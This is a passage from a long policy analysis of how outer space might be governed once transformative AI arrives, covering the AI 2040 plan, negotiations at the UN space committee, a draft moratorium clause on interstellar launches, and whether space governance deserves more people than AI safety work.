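Another safeguard is a way to void deals afterwards. Courts can already cancel a contract that someone signed under duress or by mistake, or whose terms are grossly unfair, but poor judgement alone usually isn't enough. Moorhouse would allow broader grounds for deals about future resources, as long as the judge looked only at what the parties could have known when they signed. For example, buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because the house never catches fire. The parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide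 whether their deal was badly conceived.

A voiding clause seems workable between individuals, who are subject to courts. Between great powers, it could give the winner a respectable excuse not to honor the deal, especially if the winner had trained the AI judge. A deal between great powers would therefore need very narrow grounds for voiding it, or none.

Moorhouse also considers testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, and banning harmful uses of what they gain from it. He admits that none of these safeguards is foolproof and that they would block some good deals. He prefers to start by allowing a few of the most promising kinds of deal and to permit more over time.

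### How the AI 2040 plan divides the stars

The AI Futures Project describes in some detail how a decision after superintelligence might work. Its plan, *AI 2040*, appeared in July 2026 and calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the EA Forum, lists six authors, including Kokotajlo. The plan covers the division of space in an epilogue and a separate supplement on space governance. Alexander explains that the team took this material out of the main text because it feared that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

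In the scenario, delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate a treaty for the cosmos. Universal rules forbid slavery and torture, and people receive tradable claims to space resources. The supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone may sell their claims. It also discusses distributing 10% of resources at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on, which would divide some resources early while keeping most in reserve. One scheme in the epilogue sets aside 10% for people who behaved altruistically.

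The supplement recognises that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* replies that tradable claims to galaxies would cause this same competition, since those who were rich before superintelligence could buy other people's claims. It also predicts that people would game any reward for altruism.

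The supplement accepts that defining torture precisely may take serious thought by superintelligent AI, because someone has to work out what counts as a bad experience. One reader objected that an AI system able to do this could probably settle most other moral questions with a little more time, so the delegates should ask it what an ideal civilisation would look like before they divide anything.

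One of the scenario's writers largely agreed, saying that using AI to solve these problems first was basically the right move and that the team had described a particular settlement only to make the possibilities concrete. In Alexander's summary, superintelligence also solves whatever philosophical problems it can before it helps governments plan for the stars. The supplement's division is therefore better read as one possible outcome of the talks than as a proposal for how to start them.

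The order matters because some owners might never reconsider. A believer who received a few galaxies could tell an AI system to preserve their faith forever, and others might do the same to prove their loyalty. A defender of the plan replied that religious toleration has worked better than fighting over whose values should win, and that dogmas rarely stay the same for more than a few thousand years. That history is only partly reassuring, because past believers had no machine that could prevent doubt.

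Putting philosophy first also has weaknesses. The same writer conceded that AI systems may not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. People might also reject the answers, or refuse to wait for them unless they were assured that a rival wouldn't take everything in the meantime. A guaranteed minimum share could provide that assurance while leaving most of space undivided.

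Plan A sets no deadline for superintelligence and allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. Alexander thinks the AI systems should have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe. If the delegates also waited from 2040 until 2100 to send out probes, about 110 of the ten billion galaxies would pass out of reach.

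## What advocates could do now

A government would have to propose a guaranteed minimum share of the solar system, or a ban on leaving it, and other governments would need a forum where they could accept it. Forethought's 2026 list proposes an institute and seven policies, but it describes most of the policies in one line each and doesn't identify a sponsor or procedure. Some of the policies would need only a decision by the US government, while others would need agreement among most of the world's governments, which are struggling to agree on an agenda in their main forum for space.

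### Where governments are negotiating

| Forum | Status | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| UN working group on space resources | Negotiating non-binding principles | April 2027, legal subcommittee session |
| Full UN space committee (COPUOS) | No agreed report or 2027 agenda in June 2026 | 2027, decision on the principles |
| UNISPACE IV, a proposed UN conference | Wide support in June 2026 but no consensus | July 2027, if governments agree |
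| Conference of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty | A proposal in a Harvard paper | None |
| US Congress | No mandatory licence for mining or lunar factories | 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends |
| Artemis Accords | Non-binding, without China or Russia | Signatories usually meet each autumn |

The principles on space resources are the closest to completion. The UN working group drafting them plans to finish its text in 2027, according to the UN's space office (UNOOSA, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*). The full committee would then accept the text by consensus, and the General Assembly may adopt it as a resolution. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the group published a consolidated draft in September that selected, merged or dropped many earlier alternatives, and scheduled six meetings before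 April, the first on 24 September.

Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a possible addition, under which extracting space resources would "not inherently" count as national appropriation. For anyone worried about claims to asteroids, this is the most important of the disputed sentences. The Artemis Accords contain nearly the same words, so adopting the sentence would give the American reading of the treaty some UN backing. It also sets no upper limit on extraction, so it would cover a whole asteroid as well as a bag of soil.

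Advocates could ask a friendly delegation to propose adding that extraction becomes appropriation once it leaves other countries without comparable access. Mining companies would object that investors can't tell what counts as comparable. A numerical limit would be clearer but could backfire. If the limit were half of each asteroid, for example, one company might take that much from all of them.

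The committee is in trouble. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that it now has 110 members, any of which can block a decision. In February the United States rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and in June China and several others resisted attempts to find wording that avoided the dispute. The June session ended without an agreed report, which left the committee with no agenda for 2027. Italy, which holds the chair, was to seek one in time for the General Assembly in October. A UN cash shortage shortened the session by a day and has left the space office struggling to maintain its records of registered space objects. Rules that depend on a satellite's state of registry need those records to be accurate.

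UNISPACE IV would mark the Outer Space Treaty's 60th anniversary. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* (2025) proposed 12 to 23 July 2027 and listed space resources among the topics. The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript, records support from Russia and China. The chair proposed settling the matter by a silence procedure, in which a decision passes unless somebody objects by a deadline. Austria offered to host the conference and pay part of the cost, but other members would have to cover the rest. Even if it goes ahead, governments will have had little time to prepare anything ambitious.

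Sandler proposes a more permanent forum, a conference at which parties to the Outer Space Treaty would meet every year or two to agree on what its terms mean. Any party could propose the necessary amendment, which would take effect once a majority accepted it, but the conference could interpret the treaty for all parties only if all of them joined. Sandler's draft lets the conference adopt technical standards by consensus but does not let it add to the parties' obligations. Its decisions would have legal force as agreed interpretations of the existing text. A government that disliked a decision could argue, with some support from the draft, that it imposed a new obligation.

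Sandler would start with debris, supervision of companies, liability and reporting, and leave appropriation until later. If the amendment took five years and the conference reached appropriation at its third two-yearly meeting, the parties would define it in about 2036, which could be too late if the first self-copying factory landed in 2035. Sandler also concedes that one or two countries without space programmes could paralyse the conference for unrelated reasons. Governments could move faster by declaring that COPUOS decisions count as agreed interpretations, but the members least willing to be bound could block that too.

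The United States can act alone, and its rules cover most of the world's launch capacity. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, but neither it nor the Federal Communications Commission has clear authority over a lunar mine. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse on 3 January, so advocates would need sponsors for new ones.

Artemis Accords signatories could add a shared norm without legislative approval. The norm would not include China and Russia, which regard the Accords' safety zones as a form of appropriation, and a later American president could drop it just as easily.

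### The forecast of agreements by 2027

As of December 2026, no treaty on space resources is close to signature, so Forethought's forecast of major new space agreements by around 2027 has nearly failed if it meant binding law. It could still come true in a weaker sense if the committee adopts the principles on schedule. In April 2026 the working group's chair was still aiming for consensus by 2027, according to a United Nations transcript, but in June the full committee couldn't agree on a record of its own meeting.

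Non-binding principles occasionally become law. The General Assembly adopted five sets of principles or declarations on space between 1963 and 1996, and only the first became part of a treaty, forming the core of the Outer Space Treaty four years later. The wording of the 2027 principles is therefore worth some effort, but advocates no longer have good grounds for telling donors that governments are about to settle space law.

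### An institute for AI and space

The institute is the only item on Forethought's list that advocates could start without a government's involvement. Forethought calls it a "CSET for space", after the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that analyses AI and other technologies for policymakers. The new institute would need a founder, donors, and a few people who understand both space law and AI. COPUOS has 62 permanent observers that may submit papers, and the institute could work through one of them before applying for observer status.

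Advocates' first job would be to get people discussing the subject. In an August 2025 essay, Forethought suggests that governments ignore rapid expansion into space because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. It recommends explaining the intelligence explosion to space lawyers and starting a public debate on large-scale resource use, so that negotiators have a default to start from. During a fast AI transition, ministers would have little time to commission new work and might use whatever draft already existed.

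Forethought also imagines the institute campaigning against corporate interests. It says the space industry apparently spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so small sums could have a large effect. That probably overstates what money can do, because much of SpaceX's influence comes from the US government's dependence on its rockets. Campaigning could also damage the reputation for neutrality that would make officials read the institute's work. Having a separate organisation do the campaigning would avoid this problem, but publicity about how much there is to gain in space could still make governments race harder for it.

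### Rules one country could write

Keeping orbital data centres under their home country's AI rules looks like the easiest policy on the list. A legislature would add a sentence applying its AI law to computers on any satellite that the country has registered or that its companies control. Companies that moved data centres into orbit in the 2030s would then still have to report incidents and accept audits. AI developers that already follow such rules on the ground would lose little, so the main opposition would probably come from companies that want no AI law at all. If the registering country and the developer's country both claimed authority, an operator might receive contradictory orders. A strict law could also encourage owners to register their satellites elsewhere, so it should cover companies as well as satellites.

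Reviewing payloads bound beyond Earth orbit would build on an existing procedure. Before an American launch, the FAA reviews commercial payloads that no other agency regulates, checking for threats to safety, national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations. Only a handful of missions leave Earth orbit each year, so officials could examine each one closely for equipment designed to copy itself. During the AI transition, these reviews might provide the first warning that someone was sending a seed factory.

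The present review can miss things. In 2019, an Israeli lander launched from Florida carrying thousands of microscopic animals called tardigrades, which their supplier had not disclosed to the lander's operators. A bigger gap is that the FAA has authority over launch and re-entry but not over what happens in between, so a company could send up ordinary-looking parts, assemble them in orbit and depart without another review. To close this gap, Congress would have to require approval for leaving orbit, wherever the spacecraft was built. Lunar companies and planetary scientists would oppose the delay, and operators might move their launches abroad. Collecting the designs of every advanced factory in one place for review would also attract spies.

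Export controls on self-replication technology would start with the Commerce Department, which can add items to its control list after consulting other agencies. They would aim to slow the spread of machines that could give their owner a runaway lead. The controls could target the parts a factory can't make for itself, since controlling every robot would be hopeless. If a lunar factory could make 96% of its own mass, each tonne of imported chips and instruments would support 25 tonnes of new equipment, so controlling that tonne would also slow production of the other 24.

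Exporters of robots and machine tools would resist export controls. They could point to 1999, when the United States began treating commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. A European manufacturer responded by selling satellites without American parts, some of those satellites flew on Chinese rockets, and Congress allowed looser rules in 2013. Export controls could also produce the dominance they are meant to prevent. Davidson argued that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it kept its technology at home, and export controls are the obvious way to do that. Forethought pairs export controls with "careful regulations", and limits on self-copying factories at home are probably the more important of the two.

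Laws against natural monopolies would have a similar problem with foreign rivals. A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several could, as may be true of reusable rockets. American law doesn't forbid a monopoly that a company wins by being cheaper, so Congress would need to pass a new law. Congress could make a dominant launch company carry rivals' payloads on equal terms, or split its rocket business from its AI laboratory. This would stop control of launches from automatically leading to control of orbital computing and then of lunar industry.

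SpaceX would fight such a law, and the Pentagon and NASA might side with the company because they rely on its rockets. Courts are also slow. The US government sued the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1974 and broke it up in 1984, and an industry that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in that time. The law would therefore need a limit that applied automatically, such as a maximum share of launch capacity. Breaking up SpaceX could also let a Chinese state company take the lead, and American courts would have no power over it. Payload review would become harder too, since inspectors would have more companies to watch.

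### Projects and shares that need many governments

Forethought suggests only that people start thinking of large solar projects as international and collaborative. Acting on the idea would take an agreement like the one that created Intelsat, with governments owning shares in a joint company. If the partners owned the first large array of collectors together, they would all benefit as its power was used to build more collectors, and no country would have the early lead to itself.

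Joint projects tend to be slow. The seven members of ITER, a fusion experiment in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to run the machine for the first time in 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034. A company that doubled its own array every year would far outpace a partnership that slow. SpaceX would have strong reasons to try to grow that fast, and the US government has usually preferred buying services from companies to sharing ownership with other countries. A partner that supplied the rockets and control software could also seize a joint array, so the others would need to make some essential parts themselves.

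A much more ambitious proposal, from Forethought, is to divide the solar system's resources equally among everyone alive, with portions reserved for future generations. This would require a new treaty, and the parties would have to decide whether a person's share of an asteroid counts as national appropriation. If people believed the treaty would hold, countries would have much less to gain from winning the AI race.

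The United States would probably refuse, because it has about 4% of the world's people and so would get about 4% of the resources. In Moorhouse's bargaining example with logarithmic utility, a country would accept that share only if its chance of taking everything were below about 65%. If half of all resources went into the reserve, that threshold would fall to about 58%. India and China, which together have about 35% of the world's people, would get much larger shares, though China might still prefer a split with the United States alone. A government could also exploit the reserve by claiming to speak for people who don't exist yet.

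Even a mild reference to future generations is contentious. *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), a July 2025 version of the UN principles, mentions "present and future" generations only inside square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed. More realistically, advocates could press the working group to use its final report to recommend talks on what should happen if extraction becomes very large. The group's mandate lets it recommend further work on benefit-sharing.

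### A clause on missions to other stars

The last item on Forethought's list is a moratorium on interstellar travel. It would last until people could design and enforce good government across space, or until a fixed date such as 2100. Governments might never agree that the first condition had been met, so a date is easier to use. In its August 2025 essay, Forethought suggests that advocates could get a clause restricting such travel into new space laws or treaties without much pushback. The following text, written for this report, illustrates the idea as an if-then rule.

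> 1. This article covers any object that leaves the solar system faster than 300 kilometres a second.
> 2. Each month, Parties shall report the power that they and their companies generate beyond Earth orbit, and any launcher they start to build that can bring an object to that speed. Paragraphs 3 to 5 take effect when the total power passes 100 megawatts or anyone starts to build such a launcher.
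> 3. No Party may launch a covered object, or allow its companies to do so, unless nine-tenths of the Parties approve, including four of the five that generate the most power beyond Earth orbit. After 20 years, approval by two-thirds of the Parties is enough, still including four of those five.
> 4. A scientific mission needs no vote if inspectors from three other Parties confirm that it cannot copy itself or slow down at its destination. Parties shall admit inspectors to every launcher.
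> 5. If a Party breaks this article, the others may suspend it at once, and no Party may recognise the offender's claim to anything the mission reaches.
> 6. This article expires at the end of 2100, or 30 years after paragraph 3 takes effect if that is later, unless two-thirds of the Parties renew it.

The speed limit does not restrict ordinary scientific missions, since Voyager 1 is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second. A ship travelling at 300 kilometres a second would need more than 4,000 years to reach the nearest star, so a faster ship launched later could overtake it.

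Both triggers are physical because governments could argue for years about whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. An industry with 100 megawatts could supply that in 52 days if it wasted nothing, so the first trigger comes roughly when such a probe becomes conceivable. The second trigger covers launchers on Earth, such as the ground-based laser of about 100 gigawatts that the Breakthrough Starshot project proposed in 2016 to push probes weighing a few grams to a fifth of the speed of light.

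The voting rule is meant to avoid the permanent ban that a consensus requirement could cause. If 100 parties each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing to a launch, they would reach a nine-tenths majority about 99% of the time. Real governments vote in blocs, which would make approval less certain. No single space power could block a launch under this rule, but two together could. The United States and China would probably both demand a veto. Granting it would be better than losing their participation, because they are the countries most likely to build the launchers.

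Inspectors would have to check a probe before departure, since nobody could realistically catch one that left at 99% of the speed of light. Fuel for braking would be heavy and fairly easy to find, but a thin sail that brakes against the light of the destination star might fold up small enough for inspectors to miss. Governments would also resist opening their launchers to inspection, because the launchers could double as weapons. A kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as 100,000 tonnes of TNT.

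The expiry rule lets a little over a third of the parties end the ban by refusing to renew it, which favours anyone who wants to expand. Thirty years should still be enough to learn whether better rules are possible, especially with AI doing much of the work. If it isn't, the parties that still want a ban could sign a new one, but it would not bind the others.

Forethought expects little pushback, which seems right for a vague statement of principle but not for a clause that provides for inspectors. Campaigners for space settlement helped keep the United States out of the Moon Agreement, and they would probably consider an inspection clause worse. The full text would need a treaty or a separate protocol. Congress could adopt a national version by forbidding the FAA to license covered launches until other governments agreed, though this would restrain only American operators if China did nothing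 similar.

Advocates could suggest adding one sentence to the UN principles saying that missions to use resources beyond the solar system should wait for international agreement. A government would have to propose it at one of the meetings before April. The sentence wouldn't restrict anyone for decades, but 110 governments that are already short of time would have to debate it. If that delayed agreement on what counts as appropriation, advocates would have given up a rule that might matter sooner, in the 2030s.

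## How space governance ranks among other priorities

Someone who spends a year drafting space rules can't spend that year making AI systems safer. People in effective altruism usually compare such choices by importance, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the first two scale and solvability, and defines all three so that they multiply:

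good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

Importance is how much solving the whole problem would improve the world. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the current effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person would increase that effort. One more person enlarges a five-person field by 20% and a 500-person field by 0.2%. If doubling either field would solve 1% of its problem, that person solves about 0.2% of the problem in the small field and 0.002% in the large one. Because real problems differ widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds up the scores.

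### What the assessors concluded

Tobias Baumann argued in a 2020 post that space governance did well on all three measures, but he gave no scores. He noted that existing work concentrated on short-term problems and said he had little sense of how hard it would be to improve the rules. He did not claim that improving them mattered more than shaping transformative AI directly.

According to the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours once called the subject a "potential highest priority area", meaning that it might prove to be a top problem if examined more thoroughly. 80,000 Hours is less enthusiastic in its full profile. It considers the possible stakes enormous but many parts of the field much less neglected than the other problems it prioritises. It thinks progress on debris and arms control is feasible, but expects governments and companies to follow their existing interests on most other questions. Later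 decisions could also undo whatever early work achieves. The profile includes a hopeful comparison with the US Constitution, but a footnote adds that most constitutions don't last nearly as long.

The listing has changed since then. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) refocused its "emerging priorities" on speculative issues that could become critical as AI develops. Its 2026 site menu puts space governance in that group, alongside the moral status of digital minds, while loss of control over AI and extreme power concentration are listed as "core problems". The phrase "sometimes recommended" still appears in the profile itself. The new position probably has more to do with 80,000 Hours' decision in April 2025 to concentrate on AI than with anything it learned about space.

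Forethought ranks its proposed space institute seventh of eight projects, ordered roughly by enthusiasm. Evaluating the character of AI models comes first, and a coalition of concerned AI researchers comes last. Yet space was one of only two listed projects that Forethought was working on itself, partly to find out whether its doubts were justified. MacAskill had been more positive in August 2025, when *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* listed "deep space governance" among six high-priority areas besides AI takeover and engineered pandemics.

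These ratings are not independent, because their writers overlap and 80,000 Hours names Forethought among the organisations whose research and advice it relies on.

### Who already works on it

The table gives rough staffing estimates, scored on 80,000 Hours' staffing scale, where a problem with 1,000 workers scores 6 and one with ten scores 10. Scores stop at 10 because 80,000 Hours assumes, without a thorough search, that at least $1 million a year is going towards any problem.

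| Field | People | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| All risks from AI | Fewer than 10,000 | 4 or a little more |
| AI alignment and control | About 1,000 | 6 |
| Space governance of every kind | 400–500 | 7 |
| AI-enabled power grabs | A handful | 10 |
| Space after transformative AI | About 1 in 2022, 4–5 in 2026 | 10 |

The 2022 profile gives the figure of 400–500, which includes academics, corporate planners and government agencies, but cites no source for it. The figure looks low, since four officials from each of the UN space committee's 110 member governments would already make 440.

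The estimate in the last row is more reliable because the group is small enough to count. The profile identified fewer than five researchers, whose combined work amounted to perhaps one full-time position. The 2026 figure includes only Forethought's six-month fellowship, so a few people working part-time elsewhere would change the total substantially.

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives the estimate of 1,000 for AI alignment and control. Its main list gives the other two AI figures, and "fewer than 10,000" is only an upper bound.

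Defining space governance narrowly rather than broadly makes it look about 100 times more neglected before the cap, an effect 80,000 Hours warns that narrow definitions tend to have. The narrow figure is fair only if the other two scores describe the same narrow problem, so a count of five researchers should not be combined with the benefits of cleaning up orbit. Conventional space lawyers also contribute to work on the narrow problem without meaning to. For example, a lawyer who works out when digging up lunar soil becomes appropriation is helping to settle the rule for asteroids.

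Policy researchers are already working on near-term questions in space governance. Brookings' *space exploration* page lists pieces from June and July 2026 on the governance risks of orbital data centres and on the law of space operations. Specialists in AI governance also have reason to care about these questions. Leicht, in *escape velocity*, describes data centres on the ground as one of the few things keeping AI within reach of public policy and protest. That concern applies even if no one ever settles other star systems, but it also makes work on orbital computing unlikely to stay neglected for long.

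Spending is harder to estimate. At an assumed $200,000 per person, the fellowship would cost about $1 million a year. Forethought puts the space industry's lobbying at tens of millions of dollars a year but gives no source. American companies have to disclose their total lobbying spending, but not how much goes to each subject. SpaceX has recently reported roughly $2–3 million a year. Boeing and Lockheed Martin have each reported more than $10 million, but they also lobby on aircraft and weapons. Forethought's figure is therefore plausible but could easily be several times too high or too low, depending on how much of the big contractors' spending counts as space. It also leaves out lobbying in other countries and the influence that companies gain by selling rockets to governments.

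In *Space Governance is not a cause area* (2025), Jordan Stone recounts that space governance was briefly fashionable in effective altruism and then faded, partly because the crypto exchange FTX collapsed. FTX had funded groups such as the Space Futures Initiative, and many of the people involved moved to AI safety. When the initiative started in 2022, a reader of *Announcing the Space Futures Initiative* already doubted that space governance could plausibly become important before AI reached human level.

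In *jordanstone's quick takes*, Stone has since announced that he and Chase Hamilton are spinning a new organisation out of Forethought. It will study orbital data centres, military activity beyond Earth orbit and the use of AI to track objects in space, mainly for space lawyers and officials who know little about AI. Stone expects Forethought to do less of this research as a result, so the total number of researchers may not rise much at first.

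Neglectedness alone is weak evidence that a problem deserves more people. 80,000 Hours counts it as a good sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons, and *Against neglectedness*, a forum essay, argues that 80,000 Hours still gives it too much weight. Space lawyers may have ignored transformative AI because they hadn't heard the argument for considering it, which would be a bad reason, or because they judged that nothing they wrote would survive its arrival.

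### A chain of probabilities

Suppose ten people spend ten years trying to improve one rule on off-world resources. Their work affects the long-term division of space only if several steps all happen, so the chance of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Step | Favourable | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
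| Transformative AI comes within 20 years | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Control of space is still open after that | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| An early rule survives and still restrains someone | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| The ten people change that rule | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| All four | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 50 million | 24,000 |

The first two rows have some connection to published guesses. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, gives 60% odds that some decade in the next few will see a century's worth of growth. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Stone guesses that the long-term future is about 70% decided on Earth and 30% in the solar system, with almost nothing decided at other stars. The sceptical 5% is for readers who share Davidson's suspicion that growth on Earth would decide the matter. The other two rows are guesses with much less evidence behind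 them. The record of past treaties is consistent with almost any survival rate, and nobody has measured how often a small research group changes a space treaty.

The last step matters most, accounting for 46% of the gap between the two answers on a logarithmic scale. The survival of the rule accounts for another 30%, and the timing of AI for only 7%. Certainty that transformative AI was coming would raise the favourable answer by only a quarter, to about 1 in 1,700.

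The steps also affect one another. The third figure should be higher than a general guess about treaties and superintelligence, because the second step has already ruled out a single winner. If several powers remain, they can still hurt each other, so a rule has a better chance of surviving. A reader who expects a superintelligent power to ignore every treaty is probably imagining a single winner. Timing is also less simple than the table suggests. In a comment below Bentham's Bulldog's post, Stone argues that work on space now would matter more if the intelligence explosion came closer to 2060 than 2030, because mining companies might already hold the best positions by then.

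The chances in the last row would vary greatly by rule. An aerospace engineer who commented on the forum's *space governance problem profile* thinks American policy is more actionable than broad international agreements, which fits the UN committee's recent troubles. As an encouraging example, the profile cites Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister who in 1958 proposed eradicating smallpox and helped persuade the World Health Organization. But smallpox threatened everyone, whereas a limit on asteroid mining would require the leading country to give something up.

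### What an astronomical payoff does to the answer

If the estimated chance is multiplied by the number of stars at stake, the work looks worthwhile whatever the inputs, so the result gives no reason to trust any of them. With 10²¹ stars at stake, even the sceptical chance is worth 20 trillion stars. If the sceptical inputs were so optimistic that the true chance was another billion times smaller, the work would still be worth 20,000 stars.

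The estimate can also change from a huge gain to a huge loss, because the table leaves out the chance that the ten people make the rule worse. If 55% of possible changes would help and 45% would do equal harm, the expected benefit falls by nine-tenths. If the odds are reversed, the effort produces an expected loss of the same size as that remaining gain. Nobody can tell whether the chance of helping is 55% or 45% for a rule that would first matter decades from now, in an economy run mostly by machines.

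When space governance is compared with other work on AI, the size of the payoff cancels out, because both affect roughly the same future. If the same ten people could instead cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, space governance would be 48 times better than that work on the favourable inputs and 500 times worse on the sceptical ones. Even this comparison overstates the case for space governance, because preventing extinction saves nearly all of the future's value, while dividing space more fairly improves only part of a future that would exist anyway.

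80,000 Hours says its list of priority problems depends partly on its openness to problems where it's unclear whether the work has much impact. It acknowledges that others prefer problems where they can be more confident of helping.

### A skill or a cause

Stone argues in a 2025 post that space governance is a speciality, like international policy, that people can apply to several causes. A specialist might work on preventing war between great powers, monitoring the climate from orbit or averting suffering on a vast scale. If so, comparing space governance with engineered pandemics makes as little sense as comparing pandemics with graphic design. Stone also considers calling space governance a "meta" cause, like building the effective altruism movement, in which case its specialists should spend more time building networks and supporting other fields. Stone admits that the post contradicts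 itself in places.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours kept space governance on its problem list but removed three "meta" problems: building effective altruism, improving institutional decision-making and global priorities research. It found such problems hard to rank against the problems they were meant to help solve.

Stone's argument applies better to satellites than to asteroids. Someone who writes rules against attacking early-warning satellites is working to prevent war, and should compare that work with other ways of preventing it. But a scramble for the asteroids would be a problem in its own right, and people could solve part of it. Stone made a similar point in the comments on the post, listing problems specific to space, such as the risk that mining companies accidentally change the orbits of asteroids.

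David T, a commenter there who expected to award research grants in the area, went further than Stone. He thought the career could be worthwhile but not among the ten best things a talented person could do. He saw tractability as the obstacle, because governments hold anti-satellite weapons tests even though everyone in the industry already knows they are a terrible idea. Another commenter, David Manheim, agreed that space wasn't the highest-impact area but thought a small share of effective altruists' attention could still have very large benefits.

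### Whether other work on AI comes first

Yarrow Bouchard, commenting on Bentham's Bulldog's post, objects to working on space before AI reaches human level. If that happens in ten years and progress then speeds up tenfold, people could wait and do ten years of space work in one, finishing in year 11 instead of year 10. Bouchard argues that if people don't trust AI to help with the work, they should fix that problem with AI first. Bouchard also asks why space is more urgent than drought-resistant crops.

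Stone replied that AI might not solve every problem of government, and that launch sites, mining bases and existing institutions would still give some countries and companies an advantage. Bouchard answered that if AI locks in advantages that firmly, it will also lock in dictatorships, military power and inequality on Earth. In that case, Bouchard argued, people should work on the general danger of lock-in, since they can't fix every particular injustice in ten years.

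Bouchard's arithmetic holds for research but not for bargaining, because faster research won't make a dominant leader willing to share. The second point is harder to answer. A safeguard that stopped a small group from using AI to seize power on Earth would usually also stop it from seizing the asteroids, while a space rule would do little to prevent a coup. Preventing power grabs is also about as neglected as work on space after transformative AI. For someone equally suited to both, work on concentration of power looks better, except where the two overlap, as with a company that controls both rockets and a frontier AI lab.

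### Possible harm and the case for a few specialists

Drawing attention to space could do harm. Stone built a model of how quickly someone could surround the Sun with solar collectors, but withheld it, partly for fear of revealing that this might be easier than people thought. A commenter saw no danger in publishing it. 80,000 Hours recommends research over mass campaigning because people don't yet know what good space governance looks like. It thinks cautious research is much less likely to lock in bad rules, as long as readers don't mistake it for settled advice.

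AI safety would lose little if space governance stayed a small field. Moving five people out of alignment and control would shrink that field by about 0.5% and double the number of people who study space after transformative AI. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish logarithmically, which means that growing a field from five people to ten achieves as much as growing it from 500 to 1,000. The same assumption is a reason not to make space governance a large field, because each doubling takes twice as many additional people as the last for the same gain.

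A few specialists could also be useful as insurance. It takes years to learn space law and get to know the officials who use it, and a government that suddenly needed advice on a lunar factory couldn't wait that long. Ten specialists at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year. They could spend most of their time on orbital data centres and the UN principles, which need attention whether or not anyone ever reaches other stars, and they could stop if the larger argument for space governance looked weaker.

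How well each of those ten people fits the work also matters. 80,000 Hours thinks a person may achieve 100 times as much in a job that suits them better, so fit could outweigh a large difference in priority between problems. An experienced space lawyer might therefore do more good by learning about AI than by retraining as an alignment researcher, while a machine-learning engineer would usually do better to keep working on AI.
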